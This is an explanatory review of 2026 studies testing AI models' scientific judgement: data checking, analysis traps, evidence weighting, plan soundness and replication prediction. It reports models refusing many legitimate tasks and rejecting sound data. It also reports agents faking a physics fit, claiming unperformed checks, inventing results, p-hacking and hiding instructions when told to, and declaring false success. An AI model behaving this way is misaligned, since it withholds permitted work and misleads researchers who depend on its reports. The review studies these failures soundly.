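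DISCERN has 203 tasks in the life sciences, at three levels that correspond to the steps in this story. In 79 tasks, the agent must judge whether a dataset is fit to use. In 102, it must carry out an analysis that may contain a trap. In one of these, the agent must find the regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad stretches, but the software looks for narrow peaks by default. It runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete but underestimates the marked area. In the remaining 22 tasks, the agent receives a file of evidence, may propose a hypothesis, and must answer three rounds of criticism. Huang and colleagues prepared the materials for each level separately, so the scores show where agents go wrong but not how often an error at one level ends in a false lead.

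They tested eight models and scored each level out of 100. The overall score penalizes uneven performance across levels.

| Model | Overall | Checking data | Analysis | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.1 | 86.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 71.1 |
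| GLM-5.2 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4 | 70.9 | 62.1 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 51.0 |

Newer models do better here. Astra's average score was almost twice that of GPT-4.1, the oldest model in the group. But a model's scores can vary widely between tasks. GLM-5.3 got a perfect 100 for checking protein data and 3.5 for analysing gene-editing screens. Huang and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 out of the ranking because it refused about 40% of the data and analysis tasks and all but two of the hypothesis tasks.

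The models often rejected good data. Each of the eight models judged eight sound datasets as controls, and only 19 of the 64 verdicts were correct. Opus 5 accepted five of its eight and Astra only one. This can be consistent with Livermore, where Astra's ranges were nearly always right when the simulator had no flaw, because the Livermore score depended only on the range and did not penalize false alarms in the written conclusions. Eight controls per model are too few for a precise rate, but a researcher has little reason to act on an agent's alarms if it raises them over most sound datasets.

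Agents that spotted a real problem didn't always let it affect their conclusions. Agents earned full credit for recognising the flaw in 425 evaluations of flawed analyses, but in 126 of those (30%) they earned only half credit for matching their conclusions to the analysis's reliability. The share ranged from 19% for Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek. At Livermore, Opus 5.5 could likewise identify the missing physics and still give a range that did not contain the true value.

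Some of the hypothesis tasks resembled Zhang and Li's flips. The agent first stated what it expected, then received evidence that contradicted it. Kimi accepted the evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92% of these cases, while Astra always declined. Astra often gave a reason based on the evidence, and declining can be right. But neither always declining nor nearly always accepting shows that a model can tell a surprising discovery from a mistake. In a small extension to physics, Astra did follow conflicting evidence on nuclear decay, so its refusals may be specific to biology.

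### How much should one result count?

Real evidence is usually mixed. A scientist may have a dozen related results, some closer to the question than others, and has to decide how much each should change the odds. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a forecasting test called EDB-Bio. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from published data on related drugs, genes and cells, but never the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly. It estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The full dataset has about 96,000 hypotheses, from drug experiments, gene-editing screens and studies linking genetic variants to human traits.

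Igoe and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Half of the hypotheses are true by design, so someone who knew no biology could say 50% every time and score 0.25.

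Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than that. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they assigned the higher probability to the true one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively, but their probabilities were too low overall, which cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. A model that expects most proposed effects to be absent might be right about biology in general and wrong only about a benchmark in which half the hypotheses are true. But when Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the models got worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

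The size of each change in belief is a better measure of how models treat evidence, because it doesn't depend on their initial beliefs. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's odds with how far the outcomes showed they should have moved. Every model overreacted. The worst was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, when it answered without reasoning first. When it changed the odds by a factor of 10, the outcomes justified a factor of only about 1.35. The two frontier models overreacted less. Opus 5 also gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to specific measurements that expert biologists considered more relevant.

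Training fixed much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of the small Qwen model to minimize the Brier score or a similar penalty. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time. When they trained a model on two of the fields and tested it on the third, its calibration held up, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The frontier models' weakness therefore seems to come partly from how developers train them. Igoe and colleagues did not test Astra or the Claude 5.5 models.

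### How analysis creates findings

The data discussed so far had one correct reading. In much of social science and medicine, analysts can defend several choices about which cases to exclude, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. In one study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not.

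Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with agents. They used three datasets: the referee data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a US election survey on television news and political views. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the other decisions to the agents. The agents ran 4,946 times, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Their estimates varied widely, and on the election survey even analyses that passed a validity check disagreed about the direction of the effect.

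Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. One version was neutral, a second described the hypothesis as probably false, and a third described it as true. A fourth asked the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support. A fifth added that the agent must reach this goal by any means and keep the instruction out of its report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the fifth version than with the second, depending on the dataset. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was true or probably false made a modest difference.

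Bertran and colleagues told the agents to p-hack, meaning to try analyses until one is significant. The agents usually complied, and the results show how much this can change a conclusion. The results don't show that agents p-hack without being told to. Agents also make it very easy to run the many tests that produce false positives by chance.

An automated auditor, also running on Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run and rejected invalid ones. It rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the most aggressive instructions. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between conditions but did not close it. Some of the remaining analyses were individually defensible, but the agent's selection of which to report was biased. Nobody compared the auditor's verdicts with human statisticians' judgments. In pilot runs, some agents had reported the published result of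 the referee study from memory without analysing the data, the same shortcut that Zhang and Li measured.

Milder pressure can also do harm. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to reproduce published results. One set of instructions asked them to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the original paper's. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. But when some analyses could not be completed with the material supplied, both agents made up plausible results, using numbers from the paper to fill the gaps, whereas under neutral instructions they had correctly reported the problem. If the agents were scored on how well they matched the paper, the new instructions would look like an improvement.

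Agents have one advantage over human analysts, which is that researchers can rerun them with no memory of the dataset. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses this to detect p-hacking. It replays an agent on altered versions of the data to find out whether its choice of analysis depends on the results it sees, then corrects the reported p-value accordingly. Bertran and colleagues likewise suggest running many agents and publishing the whole spread of results, along with the exact instructions.

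### A plot that matched too well

The experiments above involved traps or pressure, but Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, saw similar behaviour in ordinary work. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), published by Anthropic in March, describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. When electrons and positrons collide, a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the debris. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and gave Claude only written instructions.

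Claude had a 20-page draft after three days, and it soon looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had made theory and simulation agree in the plots by adjusting parameters instead of looking for the errors that kept them apart. He had asked for a band showing the uncertainty of the prediction, but Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it decided that source was too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. It also claimed to have verified results it had not checked, and invented terms to justify formulas it had not derived.

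The most serious mistake was in the formula that everything else depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the mistake at first, and he needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, Claude fixed it. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. These checks caught many errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

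The final paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, and Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution. The correct final plot looks much like the one Claude had faked. As with the glued joint at Livermore, a good fit was weak evidence that the theory behind it was right. Claude had also produced the fit by tampering with the analysis, so checking the plot more carefully would not have helped. Schwartz found the errors because he knew which derivations to question and which standard checks to ask for.

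This is one person's account of one project, and the models have since improved at this kind of work. The physics blog 4gravitons describes Claude Science, a newer agent, completing a difficult calculation with little guidance, using an established method, for about $1,000. That is good evidence that agents now need less help with the physics, but weaker evidence that they have become more honest about checks they skipped, because only someone who went through the working could tell.

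### Declaring success

Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, saw agents ignore much more obvious failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with as little human help as possible, three of which failed. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research and judged the results, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the papers.

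One attempt tested a new way of training a system that learns to predict its environment. The coding agent rebuilt an existing method for comparison but accidentally fed it rewards of zero, so part of it had nothing to learn from. The rebuilt method performed 95% below the published figure, which made any comparison meaningless, but the agents tested the hypothesis anyway. In another attempt, training was too slow, so the coding agent replaced the method under study with a simpler one. It ran the experiment only once, in an environment so easy that both the new method and the method it was compared with had almost no failures.

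Trehan and Chopra list six recurring faults. The agents fell back on outdated tools from their training data, simplified the method when they hit difficulties, lost track of earlier decisions, lacked practical knowledge of the field, and designed weak experiments. The sixth fault, overexcitement, is most relevant to judging results. Agents reported success despite clear failure and described modest findings as the first of their kind. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please people causes this, but they did not test it.

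They traced some of the false reports to a simpler cause, which was that the agents judging an experiment often relied on the coding agent's summaries and did not look at the raw logs. This is fixable, and the judging agents did eventually report that the comparison method was broken and that the other experiment had drifted from its plan. In the one successful attempt, an agent recognized that a proposed way of detecting harmful requests to chatbots did not work, and changed the project into a study of why it failed. A conference for papers with AI authors accepted the resulting paper. Even in this attempt, people had to point out that some of the output was degenerate and tone down the claims in the draft.

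Four attempts are too few to show how common any of these faults are, and all of the models date from 2025. Newer models would probably write better code and get stuck less often, so they would have many fewer occasions to make false reports. But they still make some. At Livermore, Claude Opus 5.5 said it had submitted answers when it had not.

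## Can models reject a flawed or weak research plan?

An agent that rejects a bad study before running it doesn't waste resources on it or have to interpret its results. But it has to decide from the hypothesis and the planned experiments alone.

### Plans without their results

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reject weak research plans. It took the plans from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews and has reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions and kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and close to agreement. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4 and weak if it was at most 2, and dropped the rest. The final set has 641 sound papers and 458 weak ones.

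A language model turned each paper into a proposal by copying out the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results. Other models then split each proposal into single claims and checked each one for support in the original paper. Ho and colleagues discarded any proposal with fewer than 70% of its claims supported.

One of the weak plans proposes using the absolute value, y = |x|, as a neural network's activation function, the simple formula the network applies to signals as they pass between layers. The plan predicts that this will suit networks that generate images. All three experiments use the same easy collection of handwritten digits, and image generation is tested only by looking at the output. The reviewers gave the plan the lowest possible score for soundness.

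Under a standard prompt, 12 models justified their view of each plan in detail and then rated its soundness as high or low. On average, they rated 91.8% of the sound plans high, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B rated 98% of the weak plans high, and even GPT-5.4, the most critical model, rated 35% of them high. Ho and colleagues call this tendency an optimism bias.

The models' verdicts did depend on what the plans contained. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound plans and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models were not simply remembering the papers either. Hiding method names changed the results by about one percentage point, and models whose training data predated the 2026 papers were just as lenient towards them as towards older papers.

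Another possible cause is the training that makes models helpful and agreeable, which Trehan and Chopra suspected of making their agents overexcited. Ho and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B with and without this training, and both versions passed about 81% of the weak plans. This suggests that the leniency arises before this training, though the evidence comes from only one model.

In the examples Ho and colleagues examined, models sometimes noticed a weakness but gave it too little weight. One plan describes a speech system that learns from sound and video together but needs only one of them when it is used. The system is meant to be more efficient, but the plan includes no measure of efficiency, such as computing time. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission but still passed the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover the measurements implicitly. Huang and colleagues similarly found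 that, with flawed analyses, agents often recognised a fault but did not adjust their conclusions.

### Strictness and discrimination

To make the models stricter, Ho and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told them to rate a plan low unless it was clearly rigorous. The share of weak plans that passed fell from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the share of sound plans that passed also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%.

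Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, can show whether the models had become better judges or only stricter ones. Suppose a judge scores each plan for soundness and passes every plan above some threshold. Sound plans score higher on average, but some weak plans score higher than some sound ones. Raising the threshold rejects more plans of both kinds without making the judge any better at telling them apart.

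The measure of discrimination is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate).

Here the hit rate is the share of sound plans that pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of weak plans that pass. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge that can't tell sound plans from weak ones has a d' of 0, however strict or lenient it is.

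Under the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97.2% of sound plans and 71.8% of weak ones, so its d' is 1.91 − 0.58, or about 1.3. Under the strict prompt, it passed 66.4% of sound plans and 27.8% of weak ones, so its d' is 0.42 + 0.59, or about 1.0. The strict prompt raised the model's threshold for passing a plan by more than a standard deviation but did not improve its ability to tell sound plans from weak ones. The table applies the same formula to eight of the models.

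| Model | Standard: sound passed | Standard: weak passed | d' | Strict: sound passed | Strict: weak passed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.3 | 66.4% | 27.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% | 62.8% | 1.3 | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 80.3% | 1.2 | 60.4% | 23.6% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 1.1 | 35.9% | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined |
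| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.5% | 0.7 | 25.0% | 12.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 0.5 | 76.1% | 60.7% | 0.4 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 84.6% | 86.2% | −0.1 | 47.0% | 49.7% | −0.1 |

No model improved noticeably under the strict prompt, which fits Ho and colleagues' conclusion that it mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. The small falls in d' don't prove that strictness made the models worse, because the formula assumes that impressions vary equally within the two groups. If they don't, d' changes with the threshold even when the judge's ability stays the same.

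The calculation also changes the ranking. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than Opus 4.6 at telling sound plans from weak ones, and it passed half as many weak plans because it had a higher threshold. Opus 4.6 discriminated better than its high false-positive rate suggests. Given one sound plan and one weak one, a judge with a d' of 1.3 should rate the sound plan higher about 83% of the time.

GPT-5.4's rejection of every plan under the strict prompt is partly reasonable, because the prompt told models to prefer a low rating whenever information was incomplete, and a short proposal extracted from a long paper always leaves something out. This is a reason to be wary of strict instructions in general, since their effect depends on how the model interprets them, and it can set the threshold anywhere.

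Access to earlier research did not clearly help either. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that looks up related papers and scores each method in a proposal from 0 to 10. With a pass mark of 8, it approved 73.3% of sound plans and 65.7% of weak ones. Ho and colleagues consider this a modest improvement because the errors are more evenly balanced. But the system separated sound plans from weak ones less well, with a d' of 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the standard prompt and 0.6 for the strict prompt on the same plans. There were only 108 weak plans, so the gap could be partly chance, but nothing suggests that the search helped the system tell the two apart.

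As with significance tests, how much a filter helps also depends on the share of plans that are sound to begin with. Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, of which 20 are sound. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 would pass about 19 sound plans and 57 weak ones, so 75% of the plans it passed would be weak, compared with 80% with no filter. Under the strict prompt, it would pass about 13 sound plans and 22 weak ones, lowering the weak share to 63% but rejecting about a third of the sound plans. Real proposals would probably be harder to sort, because Ho and colleagues excluded middling ones.

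### Choosing between proposals

A study can be soundly designed and still not be worth doing. TASTE tests whether models can choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Baig and colleagues, in a research fellowship run by Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.

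At first, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. When one preferred a certain proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They measured agreement only between researchers who had not been in the same discussion, so that one partner persuading the other would not count as progress.

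| Judgements | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and confidence alone did not raise it much. Combining them raised it to 68%, though that figure rests on only about 60 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation seems to have done more than cancel out random error. The transcripts suggest it helped because some disagreements came from problems people can settle by talking. Of 129 disagreements, 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal, 6% because the text was confusing and 9% because somebody didn't know about earlier work. It is harder to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to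 importance, novelty and practicality. A model sorted the disagreements into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

Baig and colleagues included a judgement in the benchmark only if the researcher who made it was strongly confident in it after discussion and had scored the pair at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these labels 77% of the time. The labels still depend heavily on a few people, with one researcher supplying 38 of the 92.

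Nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but that alone is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 had guessed by coin toss, the best would have done as well about half the time. Fable's steady improvement with more reasoning is better evidence. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. Newer models did not generally score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, and Opus 5 scored 51%.

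Baig and colleagues found two biases behind the poor scores. One was sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points on average, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to score worst, even though the final scores averaged over both orders.

The other was the research question that had prompted each proposal. The instructions told both people and models to judge a proposal on its merits, not on how closely it answered the question. But when two proposals answered the same question, models chose mainly by how well the proposals fit it in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by 17 points on the same-question pairs. When Fable could see the questions, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, not far below the researchers'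 76%, but only 31% on the 18 pairs with the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but this bias may explain much of Fable's shortfall. An evaluator can reduce the bias by leaving the question out.

The models also made little use of their own novelty judgments when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues separately asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. The models mostly chose the proposal they judged more important, and those judgments were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences.

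Readers of the paper objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss the proposals. Baig and colleagues agreed that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, so experts might score higher than 77% with more time.

Experienced people can choose badly too. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues chose the two they considered best from 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round without revealing their origin. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

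### Ratings from thousands of scientists

Ten researchers in one field are a narrow basis for any claim about scientific judgement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave language models the puzzle each preprint addressed, without its hypotheses, and had them propose new ones. The preprint's author then rated five of the new hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

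Bao and colleagues gave the same instructions and scale to three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that can search the web. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was no higher than 0.35 on any quality, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use the extremes made little difference.

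The models' generosity resembles the optimism bias in SoundnessBench, but it can't explain their low correlations with the scientists' ratings, because adding two points to every rating would leave the correlations unchanged. The models were also poor at telling which hypotheses the scientists would rate highly. They did slightly better when comparing two hypotheses directly, with 53% to 61% of their choices matching the scientists', but their preferences changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning.

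Models may overrate AI-generated ideas in particular. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so the AI ones may really have been more novel, but nothing in the scientists' ratings supports this. If the models are biased, the bias would affect any agent that sorts its own ideas.

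Training helped. Bao and colleagues turned Qwen3-14B, a small open model, into a reward model, which gives each hypothesis a score s. They trained it on pairs that the same scientist had rated differently, so that the probability of preferring hypothesis a to hypothesis b would be

1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)).

Two hypotheses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher scorer's chance to 73%. On new pairs in biology, the trained model picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability of being true. Across all fields, the best ready-made reward model did so 49%, 53% and 55% of the time.

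Bao and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 61% agreement they found between pairs of reviewers at 46 conferences. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers and the model judged short hypotheses. Still, the gain shows that the ratings contain a pattern that a small model can learn and that larger models miss when only prompted. Igoe and colleagues also improved a small model's use of evidence by training it.

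A reward model trained on the scientists' ratings also learns their prejudices. The scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and probable, and they knew that all the hypotheses came from AI. The model could predict well what a field finds plausible but steer researchers away from ideas that would surprise the field.

### When the labels are opinions

SoundnessBench, TASTE and the survey all score models against what people thought of a plan or an idea. This scoring penalizes a model for rejecting a plan for a good reason that the reviewers missed, and rewards it for sharing their mistakes. ICLR's reviewers had also seen the results, and impressive results could have made them more forgiving of the design.

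The reviewers had seen the results of the research, but the models had not. To test whether this explained the models' optimism bias, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models received, with one researcher per plan. The models passed 64.8% of the plans these researchers rejected, compared with 65.3% when the labels came from the reviewers' scores. The bias therefore doesn't depend on the reviewers having seen the results.

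The same data give a rough human baseline, which Ho and colleagues did not calculate. Their percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the reviewers' labels on about 260 of the 327 plans. Scored against those labels, the researchers passed 58% of the sound plans and 8% of the weak ones, for a d' of 1.6. Opus 4.6 passed 96% and 65%, for a d' of 1.3. With so few plans, that gap could be chance. The model was nearly as good as the researchers at telling sound plans from weak ones, and the main difference was that it rejected far fewer plans. In the earlier example with 20 sound plans in 100, a filter with the researchers' rates would pass about 12 sound plans and 7 weak ones.

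The objection is harder to answer for TASTE because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Its scores show how well a model could substitute for a researcher's opinion. That is useful if a laboratory wants quick feedback, but it doesn't prove that the model has good judgement. Evaluators can avoid relying on opinion by using measured outcomes, as *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* does with 11,488 pairs of ideas, or by adding the flaw to a plan themselves.

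*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell sound experimental designs from flawed ones, using 1,858 experiments from papers that leading machine-learning conferences had singled out for presentation. For each experiment, a language model wrote a faithful description of the design and a second version with one damaging change, such as letting the method see data it should not have or tuning one method more carefully than its rival. The change typically affected 2% of a description of about 1,050 words. Models saw each pair in both orders and earned credit only if they chose the sounder version both times, so guessing would score 25%.

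The original design only has to be better than the altered copy, so the label depends much less on taste. People still had to check that the changes really made the design worse, so reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined a sample. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from the reviewers' verdicts that 86% of the pairs are valid, which means even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score.

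Newer models did far better on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% and Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored about 79%, counting Opus 5's answers for the 8% of pairs that Fable declined to judge. Some of the gap may be artificial, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which lowers those models' scores. Still, the gain is large enough to make the results of SoundnessBench look dated. Ho and colleagues' leaderboard still lists only models from the original 12, and none of these tests covers Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. On TASTE, where the labels are preferences, Opus 4.6 scored 45% and Opus 5 scored 51%, a difference within the noise.

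In many of the remaining errors on Tampered ML, the model chose the flawed design even though it identified the flaw when the same two designs were shown in the opposite order. Ebadian and colleagues took the cases where a model was right in only one order and checked whether its explanation for the right answer named the planted flaw. For Opus 4.6, it did in 92% of cases. One model called the exclusion of failed runs from a win rate a red flag in one order, but praised it in the other for isolating the effect under study. Models also mistook detail for rigour. One preferred a design whose description stated that it leaked information to the method, because the original did not specify the procedure.

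Telling models that one design contained a flaw improved the scores of Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and naming the type of flaw improved them further. These gains differ from the effect of the strict prompt in SoundnessBench, because a model that must choose one of two designs can't do better by becoming stricter. The hints must have helped the models tell which design was flawed. A specific check also helped more than a general warning at Livermore. In practice nobody can tell a model in advance that a plan is flawed, but giving it separate written reviews of the two designs, without mentioning any tampering, also helped.

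An agent checking its own plan seldom has a matching version without the flaw to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design separately from 0 to 100, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared the two designs side by side. Opus 5 was still the best, but it scored the original above the flawed version only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

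## Can machines predict which findings will replicate?

A replication, which tests a published claim on new data, gives a firmer ground truth than a reviewer's score, because its outcome doesn't depend on how convincing anyone found the original paper. Replications are slow and expensive, so a machine that could predict their outcomes from the papers alone would be very useful.

### What a replication can settle

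Much of the evidence comes from SCORE, a programme on the social and behavioural sciences funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, and they sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report that 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated when tested on new data. Some papers supplied several claims, and giving every paper equal weight lowers the rate to 49%. A claim counted as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

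A replication can fail by chance even when the effect is real. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) calculate how much a failure should change a reader's mind. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, they estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero and a 25% chance that the finding would replicate in a study with the same number of participants. An effect close to zero would replicate only about 3% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a successful replication lowers the chance that the effect is close to zero from 16% to 2% (0.16 × 0.03/0.25), which is strong evidence of a real effect. A failed replication raises that chance only to 21% (0.16 × 0.97/0.75). This is weak evidence against a real effect, because most failures come from real effects that are too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

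SCORE's failed replications are more informative than this because its replications used larger samples than the original studies, with a median of 545 compared with 206. At least half of the replications had a 99.6% chance or better of detecting an effect as large as the original study reported. That chance is lower if the true effect is much smaller than reported, which the shrinkage suggests is common.

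A replication can also fail because it differs from the original. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the claim is about. A successful replication doesn't prove the claim either, since both studies may share a faulty measure.

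Researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful replication. SCORE applied 13 measures, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examined such measures at SCORE's typical sample sizes and found them unreliable for judging whether a single replication had succeeded. These problems add noise to the labels, so even an excellent forecaster will get some wrong. But this noise is less troubling than reviewers' errors, because it has little to do with how persuasive a paper is.

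### How people and machines did in SCORE

SCORE gathered human forecasts in two ways. In the repliCATS project, groups discussed each claim under a structured procedure, and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets linked to replication outcomes, and each asset's price served as a forecast.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. The median accuracy was 68% for the groups and 73% for the markets. Both had an AUC of 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, they rated the claim that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The Center's announcement gives success rates of 76% for the groups and 78% for the markets, but these figures come from whichever metric gave the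 best result.

Thirty-seven replications are too few to measure accuracy precisely, and other studies of human forecasts have similarly small samples. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

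SCORE's three machine systems did worse than its human forecasters. One was a prediction market with bots as traders. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the other techniques, which included models built on features of the papers and programs that analysed the structure of their arguments. The developers had many human judgements but few replication outcomes, and they designed the systems to predict what experts would say. The systems' scores modestly matched the overall distribution of expert ratings but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. Copying experts could have worked, given how well the human forecasters did, but a system can give high ratings as often as experts do and still give them to the wrong claims.

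A bot market had looked much better in an earlier test. Pennsylvania State University's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences reported about 90% accuracy, but the market scored only about 68 of the 192 papers. A system can reasonably abstain when it has little information, but its accuracy on a third of the papers is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. SCORE began in 2019, so its systems' failure is also weak evidence about current language models.

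### How the Brier score works

In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a competition, open to anyone, to predict which claims would replicate. It scored entries by the Brier score, the average squared error that Igoe and colleagues also used. Someone who answers 50% for every claim is always off by 0.5 and scores 0.25, however many claims replicate, so a team that scores above 0.25 did worse than that.

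The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

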